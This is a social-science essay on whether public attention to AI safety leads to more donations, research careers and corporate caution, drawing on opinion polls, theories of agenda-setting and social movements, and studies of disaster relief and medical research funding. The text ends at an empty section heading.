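# Whether public attention to AI safety converts into funding, research careers and corporate caution

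## The proposed chain from attention to action

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including harm from misuse and from systems that escape human control. People do this work at nonprofits, universities, government institutes and frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Philanthropic donors fund much of the work done outside those companies.

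AI safety has had three spells of unusual publicity. The first came in 2014–15, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* and famous scientists and entrepreneurs began to warn about AI. The second came in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when an open letter called for a pause in training and a one-sentence statement listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The third began in 2025 and has run through 2026. Many people in the field assume that such publicity helps it by bringing in donations, attracting researchers and making companies more careful. Each of these three causal claims could be true without the others.

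### The claim and the doubts about it

The simplest version of the claim is that news coverage makes people worry about AI, and worried people then give money, change careers or put pressure on companies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) covers the pressure on companies in most detail. It starts from salience, which is how much room an issue takes up in the news or in people's minds, as distinct from how worried people are. The paper argues that if enough separate groups come to care about AI, out of concern for their jobs or their children, they create "policy demand", and legislators respond with binding rules for companies on testing, audits and liability. Without salience, it argues, policymakers will not act against entrenched interests.

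Others apply the same reasoning to recruits. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, tells viewers of its video about OpenAI that AI is growing in importance to the public faster than any other issue, and that public messaging may have extremely high leverage for a short time. It then offers them career advising. Sander Volten runs the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that uses media to raise concern about AI. He launched its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) with the image of a dry forest that one news story or round of layoffs could set alight.

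The first step of the chain is the easiest to support. In a pilot experiment by the campaigner Wilson, 79% of participants reported more concern about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. But concern reported minutes after reading is weak evidence that people will go on to fund safety work or leave their jobs.

Sceptics mostly accept that attention and activity have risen together, but dispute what caused what. Some think the general public hardly matters compared with a few donors, senior researchers and officials, who respond to arguments from people they trust. ControlAI, a campaign group with a staff of three, did not need a mass movement to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures in public. Trippenbach and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that elites and institutions largely determine policy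 when an issue ranks low with voters, and they find little strong evidence that the prominent warnings since ChatGPT's release increased public interest in regulation.

Other sceptics think advances in AI itself, rather than public attention, prompt people to act. A donor who watches a new model do a week of skilled work in an afternoon can see that AI has changed without reading about it in a newspaper.

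Publicity may also backfire. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind clamped down on what their staff could publish from around 2022, and communications teams could block research that might alarm the public. If that is right, public alarm makes companies careful about what they publish, but not necessarily about what they build. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a company protecting secrets from competitors would act in much the same way, and Transformer mentions that motive too. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that industry could respond to a campaign with its own, portraying AI risk as a moral panic.

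### Coverage, awareness, worry and priority

People arguing about "public attention" often conflate four quantities: how much coverage AI gets, how many people are aware of a given danger, how worried they are, and where they rank AI among the country's problems. A person can read about AI every day, know the argument about extinction, and feel uneasy about it, but still base their vote on grocery prices.

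There is little evidence on whether the *Superintelligence* wave of 2014–15 shifted public opinion, because the series that track later waves start too late. The Pew Research Center first asked Americans in 2021 whether AI made them more concerned or more excited, the search data that Trippenbach and colleagues use begin in August 2021, and the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, ran its first awareness survey in December 2022.

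Coverage was heavy in 2023, but it is less clear whether it led people to look for more information. Trippenbach and colleagues plotted worldwide Google searches up to September 2025 and found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked, from a very low base, in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the extinction statement. The Bletchley Park summit that November, where governments and companies met to discuss AI risk, had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news broke that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The news sharply increased searches for "AI suicide", and searches for the other two terms rose too. Few people search for "AI extinction" out of general unease, so these figures probably understate interest in the subject. Trippenbach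 and colleagues themselves call search data a limited proxy and say that donation or membership records would be a more reliable guide.

Awareness has climbed more steadily. In the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker, Wave 3* (2025), the share of Americans who reported hearing a good deal about AI rose within a year from slightly more than a third to almost half. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a harder test, in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked samples of 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI, robots or computers without a prompt was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. Even with ideal sampling, each figure has a margin of error of three to five points, so the step from 12% to 15% could be noise, but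 the climb from 7% to 24% is much too large for that. Otto calls the method rough and is cautious about the 24% figure by itself, because some respondents do not take the questions seriously. Results also depend on the form of the question. When YouGov asked in August 2025 about the likeliest causes of extinction, 16% chose robots or AI, well behind nuclear war at 55% and climate change at 34%, and a little behind an asteroid.

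Worry has also grown, although what people worry about differs from poll to poll. In January 2023, the largest group of Americans, 46%, expected AI to do equal amounts of harm and good, according to a review of polling in Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*. By June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and the share who were more excited had halved to 9%, according to a Pew survey reported by TechSpot (2026). Much of this worry is about work. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten respondents thought AI would cut jobs. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before. Fear of losing work may well influence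 how people vote, but it is less obvious why it would lead them to donate to research on how to control advanced AI.

AI lags behind other issues in public priority. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), and respondents ranked AI as a smaller problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. About a year later a Swedish think tank asked Swedes the same question for Futurion's *Under ytan*, and AI came 15th of 19 problems. In the United States, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in October 2026.

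Yet Futurion cites trend data from Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, in which AI grew faster than any other issue in public debate over the past year. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point, but about AI's growing importance to members of the public, which is different from how much it is debated. Both claims are compatible with AI's low rankings, because an issue can rise faster than all the others and still be near the bottom of the list.

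### The figure of 67% to 36%

AI safety advocates were circulating a claim in 2026 that Seismic had found public concern about loss of control over AI falling from 67% to 36% in two years, despite the warnings about extinction. If true, this would seriously weaken the idea that coverage raises concern.

Seismic's own account does not support the claim that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The foundation's announcement of the survey does not list any such trend among the main findings. The survey was a single round of interviews in June 2025, so it could show a trend only if someone compared it with an earlier poll. Trippenbach and Scala, who both work at Seismic and draw on the same survey, wrote with their colleagues that November that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. They argue in that paper that extinction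 messages fail to mobilise people. A fall from 67% to 36% would have been strong evidence for their argument, but they did not use it.

They do mention other polls in which concern about AI harms fell, so the two numbers may have a real source. Perhaps someone compared two differently worded questions, or compared the share of people who were "extremely" worried with the share who were at least "moderately" worried, though this is a guess. In June 2026, loss of human control was still among the most common fears in an international poll that GZERO Media (2026) described. The figure should not count as evidence until someone produces the two questions behind it.

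If this worry stayed at about 60% through two and a half years of heavy coverage, then the first step in the chain does not work for every danger. The growth in worry since 2021 would then have to come largely from other concerns, including jobs.

### Conversion, common cause and lag

Conversion is the change in money, careers or company conduct that would not have happened without public attention. Even if coverage, worry and the priority people give the issue had all risen together, and grants had risen too, that would not show that attention brings in money.

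Funding can rise after media coverage does without being caused by it. In a hypothetical ordinary year, newspapers print 200 articles about the dangers of AI and donors give $10 million to safety research. The next January, a company releases a startling new model, and editors run more articles within days. The model also alarms donors, but their extra money goes out a year later because boards have to meet and applicants have to write proposals. Both increases are responses to the model, since no donor has read any of the articles and no editor has heard of the grants.

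| | Year 1 | Year 2 (model released in January) | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Grants | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million |

The model caused both coverage and donations to triple. Coverage rose first because journalists work faster than grant committees, and that order makes it look as if coverage caused the donations. Conversion here is zero, since donors would still give $30 million in year 3 without any of the articles.

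A second world could produce the same table. In it, the model alone would have raised grants only to $18 million, and the extra articles brought in the other $12 million, so conversion is $12 million. A reader cannot tell from the table which world it describes.

The two worlds could be told apart if another company released an equally startling model in the week a war broke out, so that the war filled the front pages and coverage of AI stayed at 200 articles. Donors starting again from $10 million would give $30 million in the first world and $18 million in the second. A coincidence like this makes a natural experiment possible because it changes attention without changing the problem itself. A burst of coverage with no new capability behind it would also help. The Raine case comes fairly close, because a death and a lawsuit determined its timing. But it drew attention to chatbots and children,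 and a donor who cares about loss of control could reasonably have ignored it.

The big waves of attention are poor tests by this standard, because the release of a more capable model can prompt both the attention and the action that follows. The 2023 letter and statement came within months of the releases of ChatGPT and its more capable successor, GPT-4. In 2026, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that works to influence policymakers, argued for using a brief window of attention and credited Anthropic's model Fable 5 with opening it.

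Delays can hide real conversion too. A student who read the extinction statement in the first year of a degree might not start a research job until 2027, so a count of researchers in 2024 would have missed the statement's effect. Causation can also run from funding to attention, since donors pay for campaigns that make news.

### What would count as success

For funding, success means that philanthropic donors give more to AI safety than they would have otherwise. Moving money from one safety group to another does not count, nor does relabeling an old grant. Any total also depends on how AI safety is defined, since only some definitions would include a grant to study deepfakes.

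The effect on careers should be measured by the number of people who work on AI safety, would otherwise be doing something else, and stay in the field. The natural unit is the full-time equivalent, which is one person's full working year. Video views, newsletter sign-ups and course applications come earlier in the chain and take little effort. More applicants for the same number of posts may lead to better hires, but they do not make the field larger.

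A company's action counts as caution here only if it gives up revenue, speed or control for safety and outsiders can check that it did. A delayed release can qualify, as can a contract that lets outside evaluators publish without the company's permission, but a statement of concern cannot. A safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, starts to count when the company follows it at the expense of revenue, speed or control. Public attention must also have made a difference, so holding back a model because the company's own tests alarmed its engineers doesn't count. If public attention also leads a company to suppress an alarming paper, that loss must be subtracted from any gain in caution.

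## Theories of what attention does to money, people and companies

Five social science theories, published between 1972 and 2007, describe ways that public attention could affect funding, research careers and corporate caution. They were developed with elections, poverty, civil rights and old-growth timber in mind, so their predictions for AI safety have to be inferred.

### What coverage puts on people's minds

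Agenda-setting is the theory that news media influence which issues people think about more than their opinions on those issues. McCombs and Shaw (1972) tested it in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served those voters. The emphasis on each main issue in the media correlated almost perfectly with its importance to voters, at 0.97 for prominent stories and 0.98 for minor ones.

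Those numbers look stronger than they are because they pool all the voters and all the outlets and cover only a handful of issues, such as foreign policy and law and order. The match was often looser for a single outlet. For prominent stories in each of *Time* and *Newsweek*, the correlation was 0.30.

McCombs and Shaw also saw the common-cause problem, that voters and editors might both be responding to the same events. They answered that voters had almost no way to follow a presidential campaign except through the news. That is convincing for 1968 but much less so for AI, which donors, students and engineers can try for themselves.

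The theory gives a reason to expect that heavy coverage will lead more people to name AI as a problem, but it does not explain what they will do about it. McCombs and Shaw did not measure donations, job changes or corporate decisions. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) reviews later studies that extend the theory to attributes, the aspects of an issue that coverage emphasizes. Under the extended theory, stories like the Raine case could make AI more salient to the public without doing the same for loss of control.

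### Why interest fades and what outlasts it

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described what happens to an issue once the public has noticed it. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** A bad situation exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events alert the public, and people feel confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
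3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a real solution would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups who benefit from the way things are. Cars cause smog and congestion, for example, but millions of Americans want to keep driving them.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it frightens them, and others get bored. Meanwhile a newer issue is usually entering its own second stage.
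5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

The last stage differs from the first because of what people built in between. Downs claims that the institutions, programmes and policies created at the peak almost always persist and often have some effect after the public has moved on. He cites the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up early in its War on Poverty and which still existed in 1972, when poverty had faded as an issue. (Congress replaced it with another agency three years later.)

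For AI safety, the cycle predicts that donations, recruitment and company promises will surge after each wave of alarm, then fall as people discover that safety may mean slower or more expensive products. Whatever was founded during the surge, such as a grant programme or a university centre, should last, so a short spell of publicity could be worth having even if the public forgets it.

It is unclear whether AI will go through the whole cycle. Downs thought that problems that do generally have three traits to some degree: most people do not suffer from them, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting, or no longer are. Catastrophic AI risk fits the first two well, since the catastrophe has not happened and both users and companies benefit from AI. It fits the third badly as long as companies keep releasing startling models. Downs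 also believed that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices them than afterwards, whereas the danger from AI may grow as the technology improves. AI could plausibly go through the second stage several times without reaching the fifth.

Downs offered the cycle as an observation, without data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it on 2,071 cases in which the US government founded, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the busiest periods came during or just after the peak of public concern. In five policy areas, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

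The 66% figure probably overstates the support for the theory. The data for the "1930s" cover less than seven years and those for the "1970s" more than twelve, which inflates the later counts. Transport is one of the five areas, yet changes to transport organisations fell from about 2.2 a year before their peak in the 1960s to about 1.8 after it. Housing, which is not one of the five, fell from about 2.4 changes a year before its peak in the 1940s to 1.5 after it. Activity in defence and welfare roughly doubled, but abolishing an agency counts as activity, so these increases do not show that the original institutions survived. They are better evidence that governments tend to keep working on a problem once they have started.

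Peters and Hogwood also point out that Downs was vague about when the third stage happens. If people learn the costs before anyone has set up an organisation, interest may die and leave nothing behind. If they learn them afterwards, agencies will already have budgets, staff and clients who will resist closure. For AI safety, this means that how quickly organisations are founded and funded during a wave of attention matters more than how much attention the wave brings.

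Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, attribute the same rise and fall to competition among problems for scarce public attention. The news media and other public arenas each have a limited "carrying capacity", so a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. Attention in one arena can also increase attention in another. For instance, a parliamentary hearing makes news, and the news can lead to another hearing.

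The two theories differ on why public interest fades. Downs would expect people to tire of AI even in a year with little other major news, once they saw how much dealing with the problem would require. If competition is the cause, AI loses attention when a war or an election dominates the news, and may regain it later. Any donations or job applications that depend on attention should then drop during the war or election.

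Concerns within a single issue also compete for attention. Hilgartner and Bosk expect successive waves of problem definitions as people promoting different problems struggle to get them onto the public agenda and keep them there. People who worry about extinction, about jobs and about children's use of chatbots compete for the same limited news coverage. AI safety groups can therefore lose attention while AI as a whole gains it.

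### Who pays and who joins

Resource mobilisation theory gives public feeling a much smaller role. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) assume that any society always has enough discontent to supply a movement with supporters, provided the movement is well organised and can draw on the resources of some established elite. Movements differ instead in their money, labour and organisation. Their example is the campaign for Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, organised older Americans when the legislation was already before Congress, so the campaign did not grow directly out of their trouble with medical bills.

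McCarthy and Zald call people who agree with a movement its adherents, and people who give it money or time its constituents. Persuading more of the public adds adherents but may add no resources. They also distinguish people who would benefit directly from a movement's success from "conscience constituents", who support it without standing to benefit directly. Rich people are the most promising conscience constituents because they have money to spare. The theory predicts that movements will grow as these sympathisers have more to spare, even if the beneficiaries are poor. The distinction is hard to apply to AI safety, since a donor who fears human extinction would also benefit from preventing it. Still, the theory suits the field, which gets most of its philanthropic money from a few donors.

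McCarthy and Zald expect unstable income from "isolated constituents", whom a group reaches by post or through the media and who never meet other supporters. These donors treat giving like an optional purchase, so it depends on their mood, the time of year and their bank balance. McCarthy and Zald themselves connect this to Downs's cycle. Small donations to AI safety should therefore rise and fall with the news, while large gifts should depend more on donors' wealth and on whom they know. But McCarthy and Zald also call conscience constituents "fickle" because they care about many things, so a field with a few rich donors could lose much of its income when one of them takes up another cause, even if the news about AI has not changed.

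In this theory, research careers depend first on money. A group with more income can hire more full-time professionals, and a movement with many organisations lets people move from one paid post to another even when particular organisations fail. People who become interested in AI safety through news coverage still need funded jobs. If this is right, attention increases the number of safety researchers mainly by increasing funding, and the number should follow grants more closely than headlines. McCarthy and Zald add that the institutions a movement targets sometimes create posts for its people, as American corporations did when they employed affirmative-action officers. Jobs on AI companies' safety teams may be posts of this kind.

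They differ from Downs on what survives a wave of attention. They expect older organisations to outlast newer ones because they have experienced staff, a known name and existing ties to donors. The NAACP, a long-established American civil rights organisation, already had a system for raising money from distant sympathisers when demand for civil rights work grew in the 1960s. Part of the disagreement may be due to the kind of institution considered, since Downs had government programmes in mind and a new charity has no government budget to support it. If so, a government AI safety institute founded during a period of alarm would have better prospects than an AI safety nonprofit founded at the same time.

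McCarthy and Zald call their theory partial, and they support its hypotheses mostly with cases from the American left. They also give attention one important role, since a group with little money can stage a protest that wins it notice, and then resources, from wealthier sympathisers. A single article that reached the right billionaire could raise more money than a year of television coverage, and a study of average donors would almost certainly miss that effect.

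### When a company gives way

Private politics is pressure that activists put on companies directly, without going through legislatures or courts. Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, model it as an offer that the company can only take or leave. The activists make a demand, promise a reward if the company agrees and threaten harm if it refuses. A company that cares only about profit gives way when

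h + r ≥ π(x₀) − π(x₁)

Here π is profit, x₀ is what the company does now and x₁ is what the activists want it to do, so the right-hand side is the cost of giving way. On the left, h is the threatened harm and r is the reward, such as public praise. The harm can be a boycott, a damaged reputation or attention from politicians. Activists can also persuade students not to work for the company, which could be a serious threat to AI companies that compete for researchers.

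Suppose campaigners ask an AI company to hold back a model for three months while outsiders test it. The company expects $500 million in profit if it releases the model on schedule and $420 million if it waits, so waiting costs $80 million. The campaigners' praise is worth $5 million to the company. In a quiet year, refusing could cost it $40 million in lost customers and recruits. Agreeing is then worth $45 million, less than the $80 million cost, so the company releases the model on schedule. In a year when AI risk leads the news, the same campaign could do $90 million of damage. Agreeing is then worth $95 million, so the company waits for the tests.

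Competition can undo this. If a rival would use the three months to take the company's customers, waiting might cost $200 million, and the company would release the model on schedule despite the publicity. A request that costs only $10 million would succeed even in the quiet year. Companies under pressure should therefore make many cheap concessions and few expensive ones, and a company that expects enormous profits from AI may not yield to any campaign. A company that does concede has a reason to persuade its rivals to do so too. When Citigroup accepted the demands of the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, its chief executive offered to telephone the next two banks on the group's list and urge them to make similar changes.

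Baron and Diermeier also model which companies activists will threaten. Some companies refuse on principle. Activists have to spend resources carrying out a threat only if the company refuses, so threatening a company that will probably give in takes fewer resources on average. If p is the probability that a company is responsive, meaning that it does not refuse on principle, the best threat in the paper's worked example is proportional to p/(1 − p). Raising p from 50% to 80% makes the threat four times as large. The Rainforest Action Network chose Ford over General Motors for its climate campaign partly because Ford's chairman seemed sympathetic, even though General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. By the same logic, the AI company that talks most about safety may attract the harshest campaigns, which gives other AI companies a reason to look stubborn.

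Attention can enter Baron and Diermeier's model by making it easier for a campaign to harm a company. It can also affect who wins if the company fights back. In that case, the campaign's chance of success is θh/(θh + f), where θ is public support for the campaign, h is the harm it inflicts and f is how hard the company fights. If h and f are equal and θ is 1, the chance is 50%; tripling public support raises it to 75%. But θ represents support rather than salience, so heavy coverage that fails to win people over would not raise it.

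Some effects of public attention would be hard to see in the news. The Rainforest Action Network wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests, so it pressured the shops that sold the wood. After Home Depot agreed to phase out old-growth timber, its competitor Lowe's agreed too, before the group had run any of the advertisements it had tailored to Lowe's customers. The threat of publicity probably decided the matter, even though there was no burst of publicity about Lowe's before its decision.

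A company can also make a concession before anyone asks. In the worked example, a voluntary change less than half the size of what a campaign would demand can prevent the campaign, provided the company trusts the activists not to demand more later. AI companies' safety frameworks could be concessions of this kind, though they could equally come from the companies' own worries.

Harsh campaigns may also help milder groups. In *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron, Neale and Rao (2016) argue that pressure from the Rainforest Action Network made Greenpeace a more appealing partner for Staples, the office-supplies retailer. An AI company facing protesters might likewise become more willing to work with a less confrontational research nonprofit.

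### Where the theories disagree about AI safety

Field-wide totals will not settle most of these disagreements. Testing Downs's theory against McCarthy and Zald's would require separate figures for small and large donors, and for organisations founded during a wave of attention and those that already existed. "No prediction" in the table means that the theory offers no mechanism for that outcome.

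| | Agenda-setting | Issue-attention cycle | Competition among problems | Resource mobilisation | Private politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should donations follow news peaks? | No prediction | Yes, up and then down | Yes, until another issue takes over | Small gifts should; large ones depend on wealth and personal ties | Donations should follow successful campaigns |
| Should gains survive the peak? | No prediction | Yes, in institutions founded at the peak | Only if the drama continues | Yes, mainly in older organisations | Only while the threat is credible |
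| What brings people into safety research? | No prediction | Posts in the new institutions | Attention, while it lasts | Funded jobs | No prediction |
| When should companies become more careful? | No prediction | Early in a wave, before people see the costs | When AI risk holds its place against other issues | When well-funded organisations press them | When harm plus reward at least equals the cost of giving way |

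## Studies from other fields on news, giving and researchers' choices

Chance events that change how much attention a problem gets without changing the problem itself are hard to find in AI safety. Economists have found such events in disaster relief and used them to show that news coverage can affect how much aid is given. The evidence on medical research funding is weaker, and studies of scientists' choices mostly measure how hard it is to change topic, whatever the reason.

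### News and money for disasters

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student at a high school near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government sent no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, a storm in India had killed 250 people and affected 40,000. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid.

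In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) compared news coverage with US relief for 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. Roughly one in ten disasters appeared on the American networks' evening news, and about one in five received relief from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first US agency on the scene.

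The worst disasters attract both reporters and aid, so a plain comparison of covered and uncovered disasters would exaggerate the effect of news. Eisensee and Strömberg avoided this in five steps:

1. **Measure the competing news.** They used the dates of the Olympic Games, since the networks ran 3.6 Olympic stories on an average day of the Games. They also measured "news pressure", the time that a typical broadcast gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day of the O. J. Simpson verdict in 1995, the top three items took sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.
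2. **Check that it has nothing to do with need.** Neither measure was related to how many people a disaster killed or affected, after allowing for country, year, month and type of disaster.
3. **Measure how far it reduces coverage of disasters.**
4. **Measure how far it reduces relief.**
5. **Divide the fall in relief by the fall in coverage.** If competing news affects relief only by keeping disasters off the air, the result is the effect of coverage on relief.

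| Competing news | Chance of coverage | Chance of relief | Implied effect of coverage on relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games under way | Down 5 points | Down 6 points | Up 110 points |
| Top three items run 2.4 minutes longer | Down 4 points | Down 3 points | Up 74 points |

The Olympic estimate of 110 percentage points is rough by itself, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100. Using both measures together and allowing for the number of people killed and affected, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 points. The standard error was 25 points, so the true effect could be as low as 20.

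This large effect applies only to disasters whose coverage depends on how much other news there is. Eisensee and Strömberg argue that these also tend to be the disasters for which the decision to send relief is close. Across all disasters, they think the average effect of coverage is unlikely to exceed 16 points. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was certain to receive relief with or without coverage, and many small disasters would have received none even with it.

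A huge story could distract officials as well as journalists, in which case relief would fall even if television had no influence. Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the four most politically charged summer Games and got the same result. They also dropped the third of observations with the heaviest news in each year, and the estimated effect of coverage on relief hardly changed, although it became less precise. Officials are unlikely to approve relief because the news is dull, so this result is hard to explain without some influence from coverage.

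However, the study is about government officials, and the first sums were small, since for most of the period an ambassador could release up to $25,000 by declaring a disaster. A foundation considering a three-year grant for AI safety research has more time to think and no voters to please. Eisensee and Strömberg could not tell whether officials were responding to lobbying by citizens, the prospect of good publicity or a sign that the public cared. Lobbying and publicity would affect a private foundation much less.

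Their distinction between marginal and settled cases does carry over. A donor who has supported AI safety for years would give regardless of coverage, just as the US government would have sent relief after the 2004 tsunami. Coverage should matter more to a wealthy person who is undecided. Eisensee and Strömberg also suspect that news has more influence where people have little direct information. Major donors to AI safety can question researchers and try the models themselves, which again suggests a smaller effect.

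The lack of identifiable victims is a bigger obstacle to coverage. Television networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage had to kill 38,920 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Loss of control over advanced AI is even harder to show on television because the catastrophe has not happened. Reporters can cover a death linked to a chatbot much more easily, and money that follows the coverage may go to preventing similar deaths.

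Private donors also respond to news, though how much is uncertain. *Media coverage and charitable giving after the 2004 tsunami* (Brown and Minty, 2008) compared daily online donations to seven American relief agencies with coverage on three evening news programmes and in two newspapers. An extra minute of television news, or an extra 700-word newspaper story, was associated with a rise of 16.5–20.8% in that day's donations, after controlling for weekends, tax incentives and days since the disaster.

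But a strong aftershock or a new death toll could increase both coverage and donations on the same day, so Brown and Minty used American military casualties in Iraq, which took up airtime for reasons unrelated to the tsunami. The estimated effect of an extra minute of coverage then fell to about 2.5%. Each agency received an average of $72,583 a day in their earlier data, so a 2.5% increase is about $1,800.

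The corrected figure is uncertain. In a 2006 working paper on eight agencies, Brown and Minty applied the same kind of correction and found no fall in the estimate, with an extra minute of coverage still raising donations by 13–14%. The corrected estimate in the journal version is four-fifths smaller. Together, the two versions are good evidence that coverage raised donations, but they don't establish by how much.

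In the working paper, donations declined as the weeks passed even when coverage did not, which fits Downs's account of fading interest. On 31 January 2005, the last day for claiming a tax deduction for 2004, donations rose by about 220% of the daily average, as much as seventeen extra minutes of news would have brought at the working paper's higher rate. Television coverage had no detectable effect on donations to two of the eight agencies and seemed to reduce donations to a third, perhaps because its usual donors gave to other agencies instead. That last result is statistically weak, and daily receipts cannot show whether people who gave to tsunami relief in January gave less to other charities later in the year.

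People could make these gifts in minutes, for victims they had just seen on television. The closest equivalent in AI safety is a small online donation after an alarming story, the kind of income that McCarthy and Zald expected to be unstable. The tsunami results support that expectation, but we can learn little from them about the large gifts the field depends on.

### Campaigns and money for research

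Relief agencies can spend a donation within days, but medical research needs money for years, so its advocates have to keep asking. Best (2012), in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, when groups devoted to single diseases became a force in American politics. For each disease and year, she recorded federal research funding, the amount of advocacy, and the number and characteristics of the people affected. According to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?*, every $1,000 spent on lobbying was followed by $25,000 more in research money for that disease the next year.

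That would be a very large return, and lobbying probably didn't cause all of it. Patient groups may lobby hardest when a promising discovery has already made Congress and scientists more interested in their disease. Best had no outside event like the Olympics to separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of that interest. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, a later study of rare diseases, also found that lobbying was associated with more political support in Congress, so the pattern does not depend on one dataset.

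Advocates changed how officials compared diseases as well as how much each one received. According to The Society Pages, they encouraged policymakers to see patients, rather than researchers, as the beneficiaries of research money. They also popularised comparisons of research dollars per death. The link between a disease's death toll and its funding grew stronger over the period, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012). But once money was seen as something patients deserved, stigmatised diseases such as lung cancer and liver disease lost out, Best said in a statement carried by Healio (2012). She also pointed to pancreatic cancer, whose patients often die before they have time to tell their stories.

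AI safety resembles pancreatic cancer in this respect, because the people a catastrophe would harm cannot campaign as survivors of something that has not happened. Officials who judged funding by dollars per death would also give nothing to a danger that has not yet killed anyone, unless they accepted a forecast of future deaths. Bereaved parents can campaign about chatbots, but Best's findings suggest that this would help research on chatbots and children more than research on loss of control.

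Best's study measured organised lobbying for government money, which differs from public attention and even more from philanthropy. Lobbyists can succeed without news coverage. If anything, her results favour McCarthy and Zald's view that organisation matters more than the amount of public concern. A field with a few large donors may need even less publicity, since its advocates can ask to meet each of them.

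Best (2019), in *Budget Battles*, found that campaigns for one disease rarely took money from others, and that they were most effective when the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was growing. By analogy, publicity about AI risk should bring in more money when donors are getting richer than when they are deciding what to cut.

The Ice Bucket Challenge of 2014 comes closer to a test of attention itself, because nothing new had happened in the disease it publicised. People filmed themselves being drenched in iced water and challenged friends to do the same or donate to fight amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The ALS Association, an American charity, reports on Giving Compass that more than 17 million people posted videos and that the campaign raised over $200 million worldwide.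 The association received $115 million, many times its annual operating budget.

The research institute RTI International evaluated the effects of the Ice Bucket Challenge donations using grant records, NIH funding records and survey data, as described in *New Report Quantifies Acceleration of ALS Research Following the Ice Bucket Challenge*. According to the ALS Association's summary of the report (2019), the donations let the association increase its annual research funding by 187%, and federal spending on ALS research also grew. The link between the donations and the association's increase is persuasive, since it could not have spent the $115 million without receiving it. The federal increase is harder to credit to the challenge without a comparison with similar diseases that had no viral campaign. The evaluators were also working with the charity whose spending they assessed.

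Money from the 2014 Ice Bucket Challenge supported work on ALS after the craze ended. The ALS Association doubled its operating budget and committed more than $89 million of the proceeds to research. Scientists already had projects waiting, including an international effort to sequence the DNA of tens of thousands of people, which the association had wanted to support but could not afford. Among the progress since the challenge, the association also lists more than twice as many specialist clinics and two new treatments, approved in 2017 and 2023. Drugs take many years to develop, so the 2017 approval probably owed little to donations made in 2014. These figures also don't show whether the people who gave in 2014 kept giving.

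This fits Downs's claim that what people build when interest peaks can outlast that interest. But the challenge was a fundraising game that included a request for money, and news coverage of AI risk rarely includes one. ALS also had visible patients, two of whom led the campaign, and trained scientists who were short of funds. An AI safety charity that received a similar windfall could spend it quickly only if enough qualified researchers were available.

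### What it takes to move researchers

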